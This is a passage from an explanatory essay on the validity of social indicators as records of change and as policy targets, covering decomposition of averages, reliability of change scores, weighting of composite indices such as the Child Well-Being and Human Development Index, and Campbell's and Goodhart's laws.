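If the shares had stayed as they were in 1970, the ratio would have risen to .68. A standard decomposition, which the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955, splits the change in an average into two parts. With $p_{g,t}$ as the share of group $g$ in year $t$ and $y_{g,t}$ as its income,

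$$\Delta \bar{y} = \sum_g \frac{p_{g,0}+p_{g,1}}{2}\,(y_{g,1}-y_{g,0}) + \sum_g \frac{y_{g,0}+y_{g,1}}{2}\,(p_{g,1}-p_{g,0})$$

For the black households in the example, higher incomes within each type add about 4.3 to the average and the shift between types subtracts about 4.2, so the average barely moves.

The overall ratio is a valid record of how black and white household incomes compared in each year. It is misleading as a record of whether black families were catching up with white families in similar circumstances, or of whether employers were treating black workers more fairly.

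Adjusting for household type is also a problem, because household type may itself result from the conditions under study. If poor job prospects for men led to fewer marriages, holding household type constant leaves out part of the damage those prospects did. *Racial earnings disparities and family structure* analysed the earnings of black and white family heads in 1976 and 1985. It found some support for family structure as an explanation of the racial earnings gap when it ignored the effect of rising female headship on labour force participation. It also found substantial effects of discrimination, and treating family structure as the result of other factors strengthened the evidence that differences in workers' endowments do not explain most of the gap. The safest practice is to publish the overall ratio alongside the ratios within each household type, since they measure different things.

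An average can stay the same while many people's circumstances change. *Longitudinal Research* points out that a rise in the share of people in service jobs is the net result of some people entering those jobs, others leaving, and the workforce itself changing through ageing and migration. Surveys that draw a new sample each time cannot separate these changes, so researchers who want to know who changed have to follow the same people.

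### Changes in behaviour towards the measure

People can change how they respond even when the form and the population stay the same. Suppose burglaries fall from 1,000 to 900, but victims now report 60 percent of them instead of 50 percent, perhaps because insurers have started to ask for a police report. The police then record 540 burglaries instead of 500, an 8 percent rise, even though the actual number fell by 10 percent.

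Surveys have the same weakness. A woman who rates her health as "good" at 30 and again at 70 may be comparing herself with people her own age both times. An unchanged question can also come to mean something different to a whole population if people's expectations of health or income rise. When people have a stake in the figure, for instance because it has become a target, they have a reason to change what they report.

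Changes in behaviour are often harder to detect than changes in the instrument or the population. A new form has a known date, and a census shows the shares of different groups, but there is no similar record of victims becoming more willing to call the police. The best check is a second measure that does not depend on the same behaviour. The US National Crime Survey, which began in the early 1970s, asked people about crimes against them, whether or not they had told the police. If police figures rise while such a survey shows a fall, a change in reporting is a likely explanation, though the survey also has errors because people forget or misdate incidents.

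A second source can also make change harder to interpret. The United States has three government sources on maternal deaths, and *Pregnancy-Related Deaths in the US, 2018-2022* reports that they often differ on trends as well as rates. The death-certificate system gives rates more than 50 percent higher than the government's separate surveillance system for pregnancy-related deaths. A constant gap would affect only the level, but when the trends also differ, someone has to find out which source changed.

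### Why a good measure of level can be a poor measure of change

A measure that ranks regions accurately in any one year may rank them badly by how much they have changed, even if the instrument, the population and people's behaviour all stay the same. Suppose an agency measures reading scores in 100 regions in two years, and the scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ across regions each year. Let the reliability $r$ be the share of that variance that comes from true differences between regions. The rest comes from chance error, which is independent from one year to the next. Let $c$ be the correlation between the regions' scores in the two years.

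The variance of the observed changes is $2\sigma^2(1-c)$. Each year contributes an error variance of $\sigma^2(1-r)$, so errors account for $2\sigma^2(1-r)$ of the total. This leaves $2\sigma^2(r-c)$ for true differences in change, and dividing that by the total gives the reliability of the difference:

$$r_D = \frac{r-c}{1-c}$$

If $r = .9$ and $c = .8$, the reliability of the changes is $.1/.2 = .5$. Half the variance in the changes is therefore error, compared with 10 percent of the variance in each year's scores. Subtracting one year's scores from the other's removes most of the stable differences between regions, which made the scores look reliable, but keeps the errors from both years. With the same $r$, a correlation of .5 would give a reliability of .8, while a correlation of .9 would give zero, because every region's true score would then have changed by the same amount.

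If scores and errors are normally distributed, the agency would rank two randomly chosen regions correctly by level about 90 percent of the time, but by improvement only 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. A league table of the "most improved" regions would therefore include many regions that ranked high mostly by luck.

Smith and Stephenson explain in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments* that repeated measurement in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, serves both to calculate measurement error and to measure true change. It is hard to do both at once because a different answer on the second occasion could reflect either. One approach is to repeat the question after a gap too short for much real change, use the differences to estimate $r$, and apply that estimate to comparisons over longer gaps.

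Such difficulties led some researchers to conclude that it was best to avoid measuring change where possible. *The Measurement of Change as the Study of the Rate of Change* traces this view to Cronbach and Furby (1970) and proposes studying rates of change instead. The formula suggests why a longer record helps. If each region keeps improving or declining at its own steady rate, doubling the interval doubles every true change and quadruples the variance of true change, while the error variance stays the same. The reliability in the example then rises from .5 to .8.

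The formula applies to ranking units, such as regions, by their change. Even when it gives a low reliability, the agency may still be able to detect a shift in the average. Suppose the standard deviation of the scores is 10 points. With $r = .9$, chance error in one region's change has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so a gain of 2 points in that region would mean little. Averaged over 100 regions, the error shrinks to about 0.45, and a national gain of 2 points would be clear. If every region had gained exactly 2 points, the reliability of the differences would be zero, although the agency could measure the national gain fairly precisely. But averaging reduces only errors that are independent across regions. An altered test affects every region at once, so adding more pupils to the 1986 NAEP sample would not have removed the error caused by changes to the test.

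### Passing one standard and failing the other

Average household size is a valid record of change. Census-takers count the people and the households, and if they keep the same definitions, a fall in the average means that fewer people live together. The average is not a valid goal, though, because there is no agreed direction of improvement. It falls both when young adults can afford to leave their parents' home and when more widowed people live alone.

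From 2003 to 2017, the American maternal mortality rate could serve as a target but not as a record of change. It meets Olson's test because it measures an outcome that almost everyone wants to reduce, and counts deaths rather than clinics or spending. A state that had fully adopted the new death certificate, with its pregnancy checkbox, could have judged its rate for a single year against a fixed goal, with some allowance for mistaken ticks. But it could not have compared that rate with its figure from before the checkbox to find out whether pregnancy had become safer.

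## How combining indicators affects both kinds of validity

Combining indicators can create a problem that none of them has alone. Suppose a government builds an index from health and schooling and sets both to 100 in the base year. Five years later, health has risen to 110 and schooling has fallen to 94. With equal weights, the composite stands at 102, an improvement. With weights of .3 for health and .7 for schooling, it stands at 98.8, a decline. If $w$ is the weight on health, the composite is

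$$C = 110w + 94(1-w) = 94 + 16w$$

which equals 100 when $w = .375$. Anyone who gives health a larger weight than that will conclude that things got better, and anyone who gives it a smaller one will conclude that they got worse.

Under the goal standard, the composite measures progress only if its weights match how much schooling people would give up for better health.

The change standard avoids such value judgements for average household size, but not for the two-part index. Even if both of the index's series are perfectly accurate, whether the total rose or fell depends on the weights when the series move in opposite directions. If every component moves in the same direction, the total does too under any set of positive weights, and the weights affect only the size of the change.

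### One series in the Child Well-Being Index

Land tested how much the health domain of the Child Well-Being Index depended on one series, the share of children and adolescents who are overweight. With that series included, the domain fell by about 23 percent from 1975 to 2001. Without it, the domain rose to about 15 percent above its 1975 level by the mid-1980s and then stayed roughly 10 to 15 percent above that level.

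The scale explains how one of six series can have so large an effect. If the other five averaged about 112 in 2001, the sixth, the overweight rate, had to be at about −100 for all six to average 77. On a scale of percentage changes, that means the overweight rate had roughly tripled. A reversed series has no lower limit on this scale, so a condition that starts out rare can outweigh everything else in its domain.

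Suppose the rate rose from 5 to 15 percent (invented figures). The builder could just as accurately have used the share of children who are not overweight, which would have fallen from 95 to 85 percent. That series would stand at about 89 instead of −100, and the health domain would be about 8 percent above its 1975 level instead of 23 percent below it. The choice between these equivalent measures acts as a hidden weight, and it can affect the result more than the published weights do.

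This choice also affects the overall index, though less. Leaving out the overweight series raises the health domain by about 35 points. Health makes up a seventh of the total, so the total rises by about 5. The index for 2001 would then have been about 109 instead of 104, and the recorded improvement since 1975 would have more than doubled.

### Components that reflect an attribute and components that define it

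Whether the builder of a composite indicator may drop an awkward data series depends on how the components relate to the construct. Maggino and Zumbo (2012), in *Measuring the quality of life and the construction of social indicators*, distinguish reflective measures from formative ones. In a reflective measure, the components are effects of one underlying attribute, so a change in the attribute affects all of them. In a formative measure, the components together determine the attribute.

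The questions on an anxiety test are reflective indicators. A person who becomes more anxious should score higher on most of them, and a question that moves against the rest is probably a poor one. The tester can drop it and still measure anxiety, perhaps more accurately. The children's health indicators in Land's index are closer to formative. A fall in infant deaths does not reduce overweight among older children, and there is little reason to expect the two to move together. Dropping the overweight series therefore changes what "health" means in the index. Land's test shows how sensitive the result is to that series, but it doesn't show that the series should be dropped.

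High correlations among components are evidence that a reflective measure is valid, because they suggest a common cause. They are neither necessary nor sufficient for a formative measure to be valid, which requires an argument for each component and each weight. For example, an average of AI safety tests may combine largely unrelated failures.

Some builders nevertheless take their weights from factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for common factors behind correlated series. In *Constructing Summary Indices of Quality of Life*, Hagerty and Land (2007) object that such weights explain as much of the variation in the data as possible but don't reflect what people care about. They cite Guterbock's study of *Money* magazine's ranking of the best places to live, which used factor analysis along with a survey of readers. Readers rated crime, the environment and health as more important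 than economics, but economic factors got too much weight in the ranking because the survey had more items on them.

Combining series also combines their measurement errors. Let $b_{i,t}$ be the systematic error in component $i$ in year $t$, after indexing. The measured change in the composite then includes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(b_{i,1}-b_{i,0})$$

Independent chance errors tend to cancel out as the number of components grows, but a break in one series stays in the total. Suppose an index weights 28 series equally, and one of them, the maternal mortality rate, doubles only because the death certificate changed. The composite falls by 100/28, or about 3.6 points, which is almost as much as the Child Well-Being Index rose in 26 years. Someone looking at the mortality series alone would see the doubling and might ask whether the certificate had changed, but a drop of 3.6 points in a composite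 looks like ordinary movement.

### Two indices of the same children

If different components define different constructs, two indices with the same name can disagree without either being wrong. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Assessing the KIDS COUNT Composite Index* (2003) compares the foundation's index, which then had 10 indicators, with Land's 28-series index and the 36-item America's Children index.

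| Index | 1990 to 2000 | 1995 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS COUNT | +14% | +12% |
| Land's index | +7% | +8% |
| America's Children | not given | +9% |

The indices agreed on the direction of every yearly change except the one from 1995 to 1996, when America's Children fell slightly and the other two rose slightly. They agreed much less on the size of the changes. A government that had promised in 1990 to improve child well-being by 10 percent within ten years would have met its target on one index and missed it on another.

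O'Hare and Bramstedt (2003) did not set out to identify which indicators caused the gap, but they note in the full working paper that Land's index included childhood obesity, which got worse in the 1990s, and left out childhood hunger, which declined. Adding hunger would have brought Land's results closer to those of KIDS COUNT.

The foundation concluded that its 10 indicators captured the most important dimensions of child well-being. The agreement on direction gives this some support, but the 1990s were an easy test. Four of Land's seven domains rose fairly steadily after the early 1990s, and when most components are improving, most ways of combining them will show improvement.

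Comparisons between states are a harder test. According to the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Testing the Validity of the KIDS COUNT State-Level Index of Child Well-Being*, five states ranked more than 10 places differently on KIDS COUNT than on a 25-item index. California and Nevada ranked higher on KIDS COUNT, while Maryland, South Carolina and Tennessee ranked lower. A governor could therefore receive praise or blame depending on which index a newspaper used.

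### The argument for equal weights

Hagerty and Land accept that people want different weights and ask which index would leave them disagreeing least. In their model, each person judges the quality of life by a weighted sum of the same standardised indicators. Let $W_i$ and $W_j$ be the weights of two people, and let $R$ be the table of correlations among the indicators. The agreement between the two people is the correlation between their personal indices,

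$$A_{ij} = \frac{W_i^{T} R\, W_j}{\sqrt{(W_i^{T} R\, W_i)(W_j^{T} R\, W_j)}}$$

Agreement between two people's indices is 1 if the indices always move together and −1 if they always move in opposite directions. With only two indicators, agreement is lowest when each person cares only about a different one, and it then equals the correlation between the two indicators.

How much people agree on a composite index depends on the data as well as on their values. Across 162 countries in 2001, the three components of the United Nations' Human Development Index all correlated with one another at .77 or higher, because people in richer countries also tend to live longer and have more education. When Hagerty and Land simulated 100 people with randomly chosen weights, the average agreement between pairs was about .96, so the choice of weights makes little difference for comparisons like this.

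Disagreement over how to weight the indicators matters more when an index tracks one country over time. The Index of Social Health follows 16 American series from 1970 onwards, and some of them moved in opposite directions. Life expectancy at 65 rose, for example, while average weekly earnings fell. The lowest correlation between two series was −.94. In the simulation, the average agreement between people's personal indices was only .40, and about 20 percent of pairs of people had indices with a correlation of zero or below. The Child Well-Being Index also tracks change over time.

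Hagerty and Land then show that agreement with an index is highest when it uses the average of everyone's weights. If nobody has surveyed those weights, the builder can only prepare for the worst case, a population split into equal camps that each care about a single indicator. The average of the camps' weights is the same for every indicator, so equal weights are the "minimax" choice, meaning they minimise the largest possible disagreement.

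This is a good argument for a builder who knows nothing about people's priorities, but its conditions are fairly narrow:

- A representative survey of people's weights will generally do better than equal weights.
- Everyone has to agree on which direction is better for each indicator. House prices fail this condition because owners want them to rise and buyers want them to fall.
- People have to judge by adding. If a longer life is worth more to someone with a decent income, a simple weighted sum leaves that out.
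- Even when two people's indices are positively correlated over 30 years, the two people can disagree about whether any particular year was better than the one before.

People may disagree less than the simulation suggests. Hagerty and Land weighted the 16 series by the priorities of 1,502 Americans from the World Values Survey, and the average agreement with an equally weighted index was .97. Most people's priorities were similar, and 95 percent called family very important. But the survey asked about only six broad areas of life, such as work and religion, not about the series themselves. People might differ more if they had to weigh infant mortality against violent crime, and Hagerty and Land expect less agreement on polarised issues such as abortion.

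The theorem also takes the list of indicators as given. If the government in the opening example splits schooling into attendance and test scores, and both stand at 94, an equally weighted average of the three series is 99.3 rather than 102, so the index shows a decline instead of an improvement.

The Child Well-Being Index weights its domains equally, so the share of children who moved to a new home in the past year counts three times as much as infant mortality. If Land had weighted the 28 series equally instead, the index would have risen by about 1.1 points from 2000 to 2001, not 1.4. The theorem can justify equal weights for domains or for series, but not the choice between them.

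Other ways of choosing weights have their own difficulties. *An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators* (2012) compared several methods on an index of economic well-being. The method that performed best was not ideal for comparing countries, and the paper concluded that equal weights "remain least objectionable". Equal weights are probably the right default, but using them is not evidence that the components matter equally.

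### Exchange rates in the Human Development Index

The rule for combining components also involves value judgements, even when the published weights are equal. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index since 1990. The index scores each country on health, education and living standards by its position between a minimum and a maximum for each. Santos and Santos (2014) recount in *Composite Indices of Development* that UNDP took the arithmetic average of the three scores until 2009, then switched to the geometric average in 2010 because it wanted the index to capture how well rounded a country's performance was.

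The difference between the arithmetic and geometric averages is largest for countries with uneven scores. With two components, a country that scores .5 and .5 has an average of .5 under either rule. A country that scores .9 and .1 also has an arithmetic average of .5, but its geometric average is only .3. NYU DRI's *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa*, a defence of the change, argues that the less a country has of something, the more it gains from an improvement in it. After a health crisis such as an HIV epidemic, better health should therefore count for more than before. The old arithmetic average could not reflect this because a point of health had the same effect on the index whether health was good or terrible.

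But both rules set an exchange rate between years of life and dollars of income. Let $y$ be income per person and $l$ life expectancy. The scores are zero at $y_0$ and $l_0$ and reach 1 at $y_1$ and $l_1$, and the income score uses the logarithm of income. For small changes, the extra income that makes up for losing a year of life is

$$V_{\text{arithmetic}} = \frac{y\,\ln(y_1/y_0)}{l_1-l_0}, \qquad V_{\text{geometric}} = \frac{y\,\ln(y/y_0)}{l-l_0}$$

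The table applies these formulas to two invented countries, using an income scale from \$160 to \$100,000 and a life expectancy scale from 20 to 85 years.

| | Poor country (\$200, 50 years) | Rich country (\$40,000, 80 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | \$20 | \$3,960 |
| Geometric average | \$1.50 | \$3,680 |

Under the arithmetic rule, a year of life is worth about 10 percent of income in both countries. Under the geometric rule, it is worth about 9 percent in the rich country but less than 1 percent in the poor one. The poor country's income is so near the bottom of the scale that its income score is almost zero, and when scores are multiplied, raising the lowest one has the largest effect.

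Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, found this pattern in the actual index. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, published on VoxEU, he calculated that the new formula valued an extra year of life in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, at \$0.51. A policy that raised annual income there by 52 cents a person and shortened the average life by a year would therefore raise the country's score. Switching to the geometric average lowered the implied value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. In the journal version, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he added that the new formula valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns, and that most users would not notice either change.

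Defenders of the index had two replies. Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi argued, according to Santos and Santos, that extra income does little to expand what people in rich countries can do or be, so anything valued in dollars looks expensive there. They said this does not mean that governments should spend more on prolonging lives in rich countries than in poor ones. Their argument reasonably explains the high figures for rich countries, but it doesn't make 51 cents a sensible value for a year of life in Zimbabwe.

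Francisco Rodríguez also argued that such trade-offs were not relevant to the index. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, pointed out that Rodríguez had agreed that the old index was deficient because its trade-offs were constant. Ravallion seems right. UNDP changed the formula to change the trade-offs, so it is fair to criticize the new ones.

His figures do not show that every geometric average is a mistake, however, because much of the problem comes from where the income scale begins. If the scale in the table started at \$100 instead of \$160, the value of a year of life in the poor country would triple, to about \$4.60. The principle that a country's worst problem should count for more can be sound even if a particular formula applies it to an absurd degree.

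Whether the exchange rate between components matters depends on how people use the index. A reader who only wants a rough idea of which countries are doing well may lose little by ignoring it. A government that treats the index as its goal also accepts the exchange rate, and an official with a stake in the total could pursue whichever component was easiest to raise. Ravallion (2011) suggested that if UNDP really believed economic growth was the overwhelming issue for Zimbabwe, it should argue for that openly instead of leaving it implicit in a formula.

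### Dashboards and single numbers

A publisher can avoid setting exchange rates between components by presenting them side by side as a dashboard. Santos and Santos describe a dilemma that the economists Norman Hicks and Paul Streeten posed for composites in 1979. If the components are highly correlated, any one of them would do almost as well as the index. If they move in different directions, averaging hides the most important information. The second case applies to the Child Well-Being Index in 2001, when the total rose although health declined.

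The first half is less convincing, because a high correlation across countries doesn't guarantee that the components will move together within one country over time. Wages and life expectancy diverged in the United States, even though people in richer countries generally live longer. A country that tracked only income would have missed this divergence.

Supporters of composites argue that people pay more attention to a single number. Streeten wrote in 1994 that such indices "have a stronger impact on the mind" than a long list of indicators. Zill (2016) writes in *Are All Indicators Created Equal?* that one purpose of the Child Well-Being Index is to draw press and public attention to how young people are doing. Maggino and Zumbo include a better chance of media coverage among their reasons for combining indicators. They add that policymakers want condensed information and clear answers about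 whether living conditions are improving.

Attention is a real benefit, since even an accurate report must be read to inform anyone, but it does not affect whether a composite score is valid. Dashboards can attract attention too. The Millennium Development Goals, which followed a declaration by 189 heads of state in 2000, used 49 separate indicators and no overall score.

A better argument for composites is that readers of a dashboard still have to combine the series if they want to know whether things are better overall. They may do it carelessly, or give most weight to whichever series supports what they already thought. Santos and Santos report the related argument that a dashboard leaves the trade-offs completely unspecified, so nobody has to defend them. Ravallion could criticise the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe implied by UNDP's formula only because UNDP had published the formula.

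Santos and Santos also report the objection that dashboards do not show whether the same people suffer several deprivations at once. Most composites have the same fault. If 20 percent of families are poor and 20 percent have a sick child, neither the two figures nor their average shows whether these are the same families. To find out, researchers need data on both conditions from the same households. UNDP's Multidimensional Poverty Index is built from such data, and deprived households are identified before they are added up.

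Publishers can use both formats. For the goal standard, they can publish the total with its components and the exchange rates it implies, so that readers can check the priorities against their own. For the change standard, they should put the components first, since each can be a valid record whatever its weight. Publishers who also want a headline can recalculate the total under a range of plausible weights and announce an improvement only if it appears under all of them. In the two-part example, weights on health from .3 to .7 give totals from 98.8 to 105.2, so the accurate headline would be that health rose and schooling fell.

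## Why an indicator behaves differently once it is a target

An indicator becomes a target when people gain by reaching a certain value or lose by missing it. They then have a reason to change the figure, and any gap between the figure and the goal matters more than it did when the figure was only published.

### Gaps that exist before anyone responds

Etzioni and Lehman (1967), in *Some Dangers in "Valid" Social Measurement*, identified three ways social measurement can mislead planners. One is fractional measurement, in which the statistic does not fully match the concept, often because it covers only part of it, as a test of reading and arithmetic covers only part of education. Another is indirect measurement, in which planners rely on data collected for another purpose, such as police records of complaints, which exist mainly to help officers manage their cases.

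Formalistic-aggregative measurement sums facts about individuals to measure an attribute of their group, but the sum may describe that attribute poorly. Suppose a city measures how united its neighbourhoods are by the average number of local friends each resident has. A neighbourhood split into two hostile camps could score as high as one where everybody gets along.

Etzioni and Lehman warned that these gaps may lead planners to draw false conclusions and base bad policies on them, or to overlook the parts of a concept that policy could most easily change. If a health index consists only of death rates, which tend to move slowly, a government might conclude that it can do little about health, although it could shorten waiting times within a year.

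None of this requires dishonesty, but rewards make it worse. If a school's funding depends on reading and arithmetic, its teachers can cut everything else without reducing that funding. If a police force's budget depends on recorded complaints, the officers who record them have a stake in how many they record. Fractional and formalistic-aggregative measurement mainly weaken an indicator under the goal standard, because a rise in the indicator may not be progress on the whole concept. Indirect measurement is also a risk under the change standard, because the agency that keeps the records can alter them for its own reasons.

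### Campbell's two claims

The psychologist Donald Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) proposed two "pessimistic laws", now usually cited together as Campbell's law. The more a society uses a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to distort the social process it is supposed to monitor.

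Corruption of an indicator and distortion of the activity it measures can each happen without the other. A clerk who invents exam results corrupts the indicator without changing what happens in any classroom. A teacher who drops history to make time for arithmetic distorts schooling, although the arithmetic scores may still be accurate. Corruption makes an indicator fail the change standard because the figure moves when the condition does not. Distortion makes it fail the goal standard because Olson's definition requires other things to remain equal, and they no longer do.

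Campbell considered test scores valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence. He argued that once the scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and distort what schools do.

Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, but his comparison of Chicago's elections with its census is quite persuasive. The elections had elaborate precautions against fraud, while the census had few, and those were easy to evade. People nevertheless trusted the census more than the vote count, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly any political decision had depended on the census. Still, he noted that the census and the cost-of-living index seemed fairly resistant to distortion, so the amount of pressure on a figure cannot be the only thing that determines whether it gets distorted.

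### Goodhart's remark and Strathern's version

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s several central banks set targets for money growth because the money stock had previously moved together with spending and prices. In an account reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that he expected these relationships to weaken somewhat after the oil shock and property crash of 1973–74. He was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke, and says in Radix UK's *Big data* that he is better known for this "throwaway line" than for his serious articles.

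Such a regularity can collapse even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose a central bank restricts one kind of bank deposit and savers move their money into another kind that the official total leaves out. The total falls, but people can spend as much as before. The old relationship between the total and spending held only while savers had no reason to move their money. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper from 1986, argues more generally that policy can't rely on relationships that depend on past policies, because people's responses depend on what they expect policymakers to do. It adds that small changes in policy may leave behaviour largely unaffected, since responding is costly.

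In the deposit example, the official total is still an accurate record of the deposits it covers, so it passes the change standard. But it fails the goal standard, because a fall in the total no longer means that the bank is closer to stable prices.

The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Writing about universities in *'Improving ratings'*, Strathern (1997) argued that audit "does more than monitor". Her wording is closer to Campbell's corruption claim than to Goodhart's remark, because it concerns the quality of a measure rather than a relationship between two variables. It is also stronger than Goodhart's remark, which was only that regularities "tend" to collapse, and it leaves open whether the target did any good.

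### A target that helps the goal and ruins the tracker

Consider a public body that can raise its index in two ways. It can make real improvement, $r$, or index-only improvement, $g$, for example by reclassifying cases. The government sees only the total and pays $b$ for each point. Each activity gets harder the more the body does of it, and a higher $k$ makes gaming cheaper. The body chooses $r$ and $g$ to maximise its payment minus its costs:

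$$b(r+g) - \frac{r^2}{2} - \frac{g^2}{2k}$$

When real improvement is at level $r$, a little more costs $r$ per point and earns $b$, so the body keeps improving until $r = b$. When gaming is at level $g$, a little more costs $g/k$ per point and also earns $b$, so the body keeps gaming until $g = kb$. With $b = 1$ and $k = 2$, real improvement is 1 and gaming is 2, so the index rises by 3 while the condition rises by 1.

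Without the payment, this body would have improved nothing, so the target helped the goal. But two thirds of the recorded improvement is not real, so the indicator no longer works as a tracker of change.

The real share of the rise is $1/(1+k)$, whatever the size of the payment. Anyone who knew $k$ could divide the index by $1+k$ to find the actual condition, but outsiders seldom know $k$, and it changes as staff learn. If $k$ goes from 2 to 3, the index rises from 3 to 4 even though the condition stays at 1. If $k$ and the payment both stayed fixed, gaming would add a constant systematic error, which would cancel out when comparing two years under the target. Comparisons with years before the target would still be wrong.

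Whether the target was worth having also depends on its cost. Suppose a real point is worth 1 to the public, and the payment merely moves money from the government to the body. The body spends 0.5 on real improvement and 1 on gaming, so society spends 1.5 to gain 1. In general the net benefit is

$$b - \frac{(1+k)\,b^2}{2}$$

which is largest when $b = 1/(1+k)$. With $k = 2$, a payment of 1/3 yields a net benefit of 1/6, while a payment of 1 yields a loss of 1/2. The easier gaming is, the weaker the reward should be.

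### When gaming takes the place of real work

In this model, gaming doesn't make real work harder, but in most offices both take up the same staff's time. Suppose a body has four units of effort, each of which yields either one point of real improvement, which also raises the index by one, or two points on the index alone. Before the target, staff who care about the goal put all four units into real work, so the index and the condition are both at 4. If only the index counts, they put all four into gaming. The index then rises to 8, and real improvement falls from 4 to 0.

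The reward needed to cause this depends on how much the staff value real improvement. Suppose they value each real point at $v$, in addition to the payment of $b$ for every point on the index. A unit of real work is then worth $b + v$ to them and a unit of gaming is worth $2b$, so they keep doing real work while $b$ is less than $v$ and put all their effort into gaming once $b$ exceeds $v$. Real offices would probably change more gradually, since the easiest ways of gaming run out, but larger bonuses would still lead to more gaming, which agrees with Campbell's view that the pressure grows with use. Once staff switch, the index fails both standards, because it rises by 4 while the condition gets worse by 4.

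The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the general analysis in 1991. In their multitask model, an employee divides attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a bigger bonus for an easily measured task draws attention away from the rest. If the neglected tasks matter enough, and the employee will do some of every task without a bonus, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage.

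Holmström and Milgrom's employee does not have to fake anything. Campbell cites the sociologist Peter Blau on an employment office that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled. Their interviews became quick and ineffective. The case count could be accurate and pass the change standard, but it failed the goal standard because more cases no longer meant more help for people looking for work.

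A composite makes officials choose among its components in the same way. Suppose component $i$ has weight $w_i$, and improving it by $x_i$ points costs $c_i x_i^2/2$. Officials who earn $b$ for each point of the composite will choose

$$x_i = \frac{b\,w_i}{c_i}$$

Once an index becomes a target, its weights determine how officials spend money, whereas before they affected only a headline. If health and schooling have equal weights but health is four times as costly to improve, schooling will improve four times as much. That is efficient if people value the two equally. If they value health twice as much as schooling, health should improve half as much as schooling, but officials will improve it only a quarter as much. A condition left out of the index has a weight of zero, so officials make no effort to improve it.

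### Errors that need no dishonesty

Targets can also mislead when nobody responds to them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Only the adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own aims.

Regressional error occurs whenever someone selects on an imperfect measure, even if no one manipulates it. If the measure is the goal plus random noise, the highest scorers tend to be both good and lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an article on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidates will be better than average, but usually not as good as their height suggests.

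The size of the error depends on the measure's reliability, which is the share of the variance in scores that is real. If scores and errors are normally distributed and reliability is .8, regions that score 20 points above the mean are truly 16 points above it on average. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this variant is the easiest to deal with, because a statistician can use Bayes' theorem to correct for the expected luck. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both descriptions are fair, because the correction stops officials from expecting too much, but if every region's score is equally reliable, it doesn't change the ranking, so they still pick the same regions.

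Selecting this way usually still serves the goal, since the chosen regions really are better than average. The error does more damage under the change standard. Suppose nothing changes in any region and officials send help to those that scored 20 points below the average. Next year these regions will score about 16 below, because part of the original gap was bad luck. The officials could honestly report a 4-point gain even though nothing had improved.

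Extremal error arises when selection takes officials beyond the range in which anyone has observed the relationship. Suppose parkland affects a city's welfare as

$$G = M - \frac{M^2}{20}$$

where $M$ is the amount of parkland and $G$ the benefit. Planners who have seen only values of $M$ up to 4 will find something close to a straight line, with benefits of 1.8 at 2 and 3.2 at 4. If they keep adding parks, the benefit peaks at 5 when $M$ is 10 and is back to zero when $M$ is 20, because parks have taken the land people need for housing. The parkland figure is accurate throughout, so only the goal standard fails. But an instrument can also fail at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. A gauge like that fails the change standard, since it misses part of any further increase.

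*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats the regressional and extremal kinds as mistakes of over-optimisation that people should be able to avoid.

In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A city might close half its police stations to save money, which makes crimes harder to report. Recorded crime falls, and the mayor has broken the change standard without intending to hide anything. An intervention can also alter the condition that planners measured, even if they understand how the system works. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that enough windmills in one area will change the wind speeds that justified building them. Goodhart's monetary targets seem closest to the causal variant, although Manheim and Garrabrant say their categories do not match his original remarks.

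The adversarial variant covers people who exploit the measure for their own purposes. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The public body that games its index is another example, because the government gave it a reason to care about the index. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases without any such reward, in which someone who knows how officials will select arranges for the selection to serve other ends. Gaming of this kind usually makes the index fail the change standard, and also the goal standard if it displaces real work.

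### How extreme the errors can be

How selective officials can safely be depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a light tail if extreme values are so rare that they hardly matter, as with the normal distribution. It has a heavy tail if they are rare but still common enough to matter, as with the sizes of cities or fortunes.

In a hypothetical example, a ministry scores 10,000 local programmes and wants to expand the best. The programmes' true effects are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one version, the measurement errors have the same distribution. In the other, the ministry measures every programme exactly except for 10 random ones, which get an extra 10 points through a recording mistake. The table gives the average true effect of the programmes the ministry selects.

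| Programmes selected | Normal errors | Rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Top 100 | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| Top 10 | 2.38 | 0 |

Stricter selection keeps finding better programmes if the errors are normal. If the errors are rare and huge, it works even better at first, but the top 10 programmes are then the 10 with huge errors, which are no better than programmes chosen at random. These errors raise the average score of all 10,000 programmes by only 0.01, so the same data could track the national average well and still be useless for choosing the best programmes.

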